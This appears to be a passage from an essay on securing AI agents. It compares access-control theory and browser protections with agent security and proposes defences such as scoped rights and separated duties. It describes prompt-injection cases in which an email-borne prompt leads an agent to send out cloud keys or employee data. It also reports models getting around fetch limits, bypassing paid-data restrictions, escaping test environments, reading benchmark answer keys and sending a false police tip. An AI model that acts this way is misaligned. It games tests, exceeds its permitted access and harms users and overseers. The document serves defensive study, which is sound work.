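In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another user the right to read the file. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it before.

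Harrison and colleagues showed that such commands can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and the rights it holds over itself record the symbol in that cell.
2. Each command changes these rights just as the machine would change its tape.
3. One particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state.

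No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right will leak would solve that problem too, so it cannot exist.

The result does not rule out proving a particular system safe, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems. They found an algorithm that decides safety for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though such a system cannot create a file and record its owner in one command. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this case is. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer-security textbook, adds that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more practical exception in the same year as the original result. In their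 system, the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Agent systems come close to the difficult case when agents can start sub-agents, install tools and pass on rights. Designers can avoid it by restricting how rights change. In DelegateGuard, for example, a sub-agent's rights must fall within its parent's, so no chain of sub-agents can gain a right outside the first grant.

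*Tether* (2026) also checks one policy at a time. It tries to prove that the policy never lets an agent reach a specified bad state, such as having secret data in its context, however long the agent runs. If it cannot, it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches that state. The policy in its benchmark has 24 rules plus many exceptions, so a person could easily miss a harmful combination.

Harrison and colleagues also noted that the owner of a right can always give it away, so if the analysis includes the owner, the answer is trivially that the right can leak. They suggested leaving out the owner and anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on. Ana can leave herself out, but she cannot safely leave out an agent that uses her rights and reads strangers' text.

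### A harmful request from the user

An agent can also do harm without anyone gaining a new access right. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee pasted a prompt from a deceptive email into Claude, which sent the employee's cloud keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

A check on intent misses this theft because the user's request included reading the keys and uploading them. A system that derives permissions from the request could miss it for the same reason. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

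A file boundary or a network rule would have stopped the theft without blocking useful work, because an ordinary coding task needs neither the keys nor the attacker's server. These limits don't help when an attack needs only the access that the task requires. If the prompt had asked Claude to add a subtle security flaw to the project's code, it could have done so without leaving the project folder or using the network. Investigators may also find little evidence. Anthropic warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

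Agents have also misused permitted actions when no attacker was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In one case it sent police a false murder tip during a test, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. A website that takes tips from the public has to accept them from strangers, so access control offers little protection against a false one. An operator could forbid the agent to submit any form, but that would also rule out many useful tasks.

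### Instructions that an agent has to follow

An agent cannot ignore every instruction that its user did not write. If Ana asks it to install a program, for example, the installation steps are in documentation that a stranger wrote.

The closest older problem is dynamic code loading, as when a web page brings in outside scripts. Christodorescu and colleagues list four protections that make it tolerable in browsers:

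- Content Security Policy controls which outside scripts a page may load.
- The Same-Origin Policy restricts which data a script from another site may read.
- Sandboxed frames isolate outside content from the rest of the page.
- Subresource Integrity checks that a script has not changed since the developer approved it.

Christodorescu and colleagues identify three limits to the comparison between browsers and agents. A browser usually knows where a script came from because it loads the script from an explicit web address over an encrypted connection, but the source of an instruction to an agent is hard to establish. A browser can also confine a script in its own sandbox, while an agent relies on training to keep instructions separate, and that training works only some of the time. Finally, a website's owner chooses which code to include, but an agent's user often gives an incomplete request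 and expects the agent to find the remaining instructions.

CaMeL and FIDES address the first two differences, which are partly engineering problems, by labelling data and keeping untrusted text away from the main model. The third is harder because the user wants the agent to accept instructions that nobody has approved in advance.

A tool can still cause harm after a user approves it. Users can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and keep the same version, but the provider of a remote tool can change it after approval. Even a trustworthy tool that hasn't changed can deliver a malicious document. Anthropic had a related problem after the February exercise, when staff shared the harmful prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked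 up the prompt.

### Routes that nobody blocked

An agent may also find a harmful route to a legitimate goal by itself. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, including in ways nobody thought to forbid. Claude has searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and has identified the benchmark it was taking so that it could decrypt the answer key. Even a monitor that works perfectly will allow the history search if the test designer has let the agent read the whole project, because that includes the history.

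Anthropic's October 2026 report describes similar behaviour outside coding tests. Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. More seriously, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models under test that year reached other organisations' real systems from environments meant to contain them.

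Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way a program can send one, and some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An ordinary program uses a hidden way to send messages only if its code contains one or an attacker adds one, but an agent can search for one during its task.

This also makes monitors harder to test. Ray shows that recordings of an unmonitored agent may not predict how well a monitor will perform, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. A monitor that blocks every bad action in a recording may do worse in use if the agent responds to a refusal by trying something that isn't in the recording.

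### Five problems without an operating-system counterpart

Li and colleagues list five problems for which they believe no operating-system defence can be applied directly to agents. In each case, the usual defence relies on a property that agents lack.

| Problem | In an operating system | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes its own audit log | The kernel writes the log | No reliable record against which to check other defences |
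| A resumed session trusts its saved file | The system restores a program's actual state | Anyone who can edit the file can insert a message from the "user" |
| There is no trusted clock | Programs read a clock they cannot set | A tool can supply a false time |
| Errors arrive as ordinary language | The kernel returns an error code | Whoever writes the error text can influence the next action |
| Tokens are both computing effort and money | Limits cover memory, processor time and similar resources | An attack that exhausts them also runs up a bill |

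If a tool returns a false date, an agent told not to release software until a certain day may release it early, and an expired credential may look valid. An agent without a shell may have no second source for the date.

Some of these problems are less new than "without a counterpart" suggests. An outside log and signed session records would restore familiar protections, and Li and colleagues propose that the harness also supply the time and check time limits outside the model. Companies have long charged for computation, as Tymshare did when it sold computer time in the 1970s. A cap on a task's total spending is a safety property, so an ordinary monitor can enforce it.

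Error messages are harder to fix. A harness could replace them with predefined codes, but an agent repairing a program needs to know what went wrong, and the useful details often quote a file or web page. Here too, the agent has to act on text that a stranger may have written.

### Whether an unpredictable program is anything new

A sceptic could reply that operating systems have never needed programs to be predictable. Anderson's panel planned for users who wrote programs to take over the machine, and a kernel refuses a forbidden request whether it comes from a bug, a criminal or a language model. On this view, agents cause trouble because their developers left out standard protections. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued after the 2026 test incidents that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome.

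Much of the evidence supports this reply. File and network limits would have stopped the February theft without requiring any understanding of Claude. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* admits that the company's tests had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when they needed several. But it also says that the company does not regard the incidents as only operational problems.

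The reply is right about anything an agent has no right to access. If Ana's agent cannot access her private keys, it cannot misuse them, however unpredictable it is. The reply is weaker about how an agent uses the rights it does have. An operating system can treat a suspicious program as hostile and refuse it nearly everything, because it does not have to make the program useful. An agent with almost no rights would be safe, but it could not do Ana's work.

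Older systems also relied heavily on the people who wrote and tested the programs. The kernel let Ana's editor overwrite her thesis without checking whether it saved the right text, and she relied on the editor's developers to make it work properly. Schneider's theorem applied to that editor too, so the limits of monitors are old. But neither an agent's developers nor Ana can test every sequence of actions in advance, because the agent chooses the sequence during the task. Testing, one of the things that made up for those limits, is therefore less effective for agents.

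### Treating an agent as a fallible employee

Organisations already give rights to people who may misunderstand instructions or be tricked. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to sometimes mislead the worker, so other systems cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the same job would have, and to apply them to the agent.

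The comparison fits recent attacks well. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 attack in which an email resembling routine correspondence about staff changes claimed that the assistant had permission to send employee details to an outside address. In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time. Filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has also compared prompt injection to scams on people and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

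Separated duties could work like this for refunds:

1. The agent reads the customer's complaint and proposes a refund.
2. An ordinary program checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the amount does not exceed the price.
3. The program pays small refunds up to a daily total and sends larger ones to a person.
4. The agent has no access to the payment system, so it cannot skip these steps.

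The program cannot verify that the parcel arrived broken. But if the daily limit is $1,000, an attacker must also deceive a person to get more than that in a day, however persuasive the complaints are. No monitor can enforce a rule to pay only honest claims, so the company limits its losses instead.

The comparison becomes misleading if the second employee is another copy of the same model. The chance that a false claim gets past both is

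P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first was).

Suppose an agent and its reviewer are each fooled by false claims one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a false claim gets past both one time in a hundred. But if they are copies of the same model reading the same message, they may fail on the same claims, and the rate could stay close to one in ten. A reviewer with a different model or different information would help, as would a fixed rule.

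A trick that fools one agent may also work on thousands of its copies the same day, whereas one that fools an employee may fail on the next. Limits on each action are therefore not enough without a limit on their combined total. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters some dishonest employees, but a company cannot assume that it deters a model.

To limit approval fatigue, companies can reserve human review for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, and let agents make easily reversible changes without approval. OpenAI applies a version of this to data leaks. A separate mechanism called Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact information and asks for confirmation. A refund reviewer likewise needs to see the original order and the customer's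 own message, not just the agent's summary, because an agent that has been fooled will also write a misleading summary.
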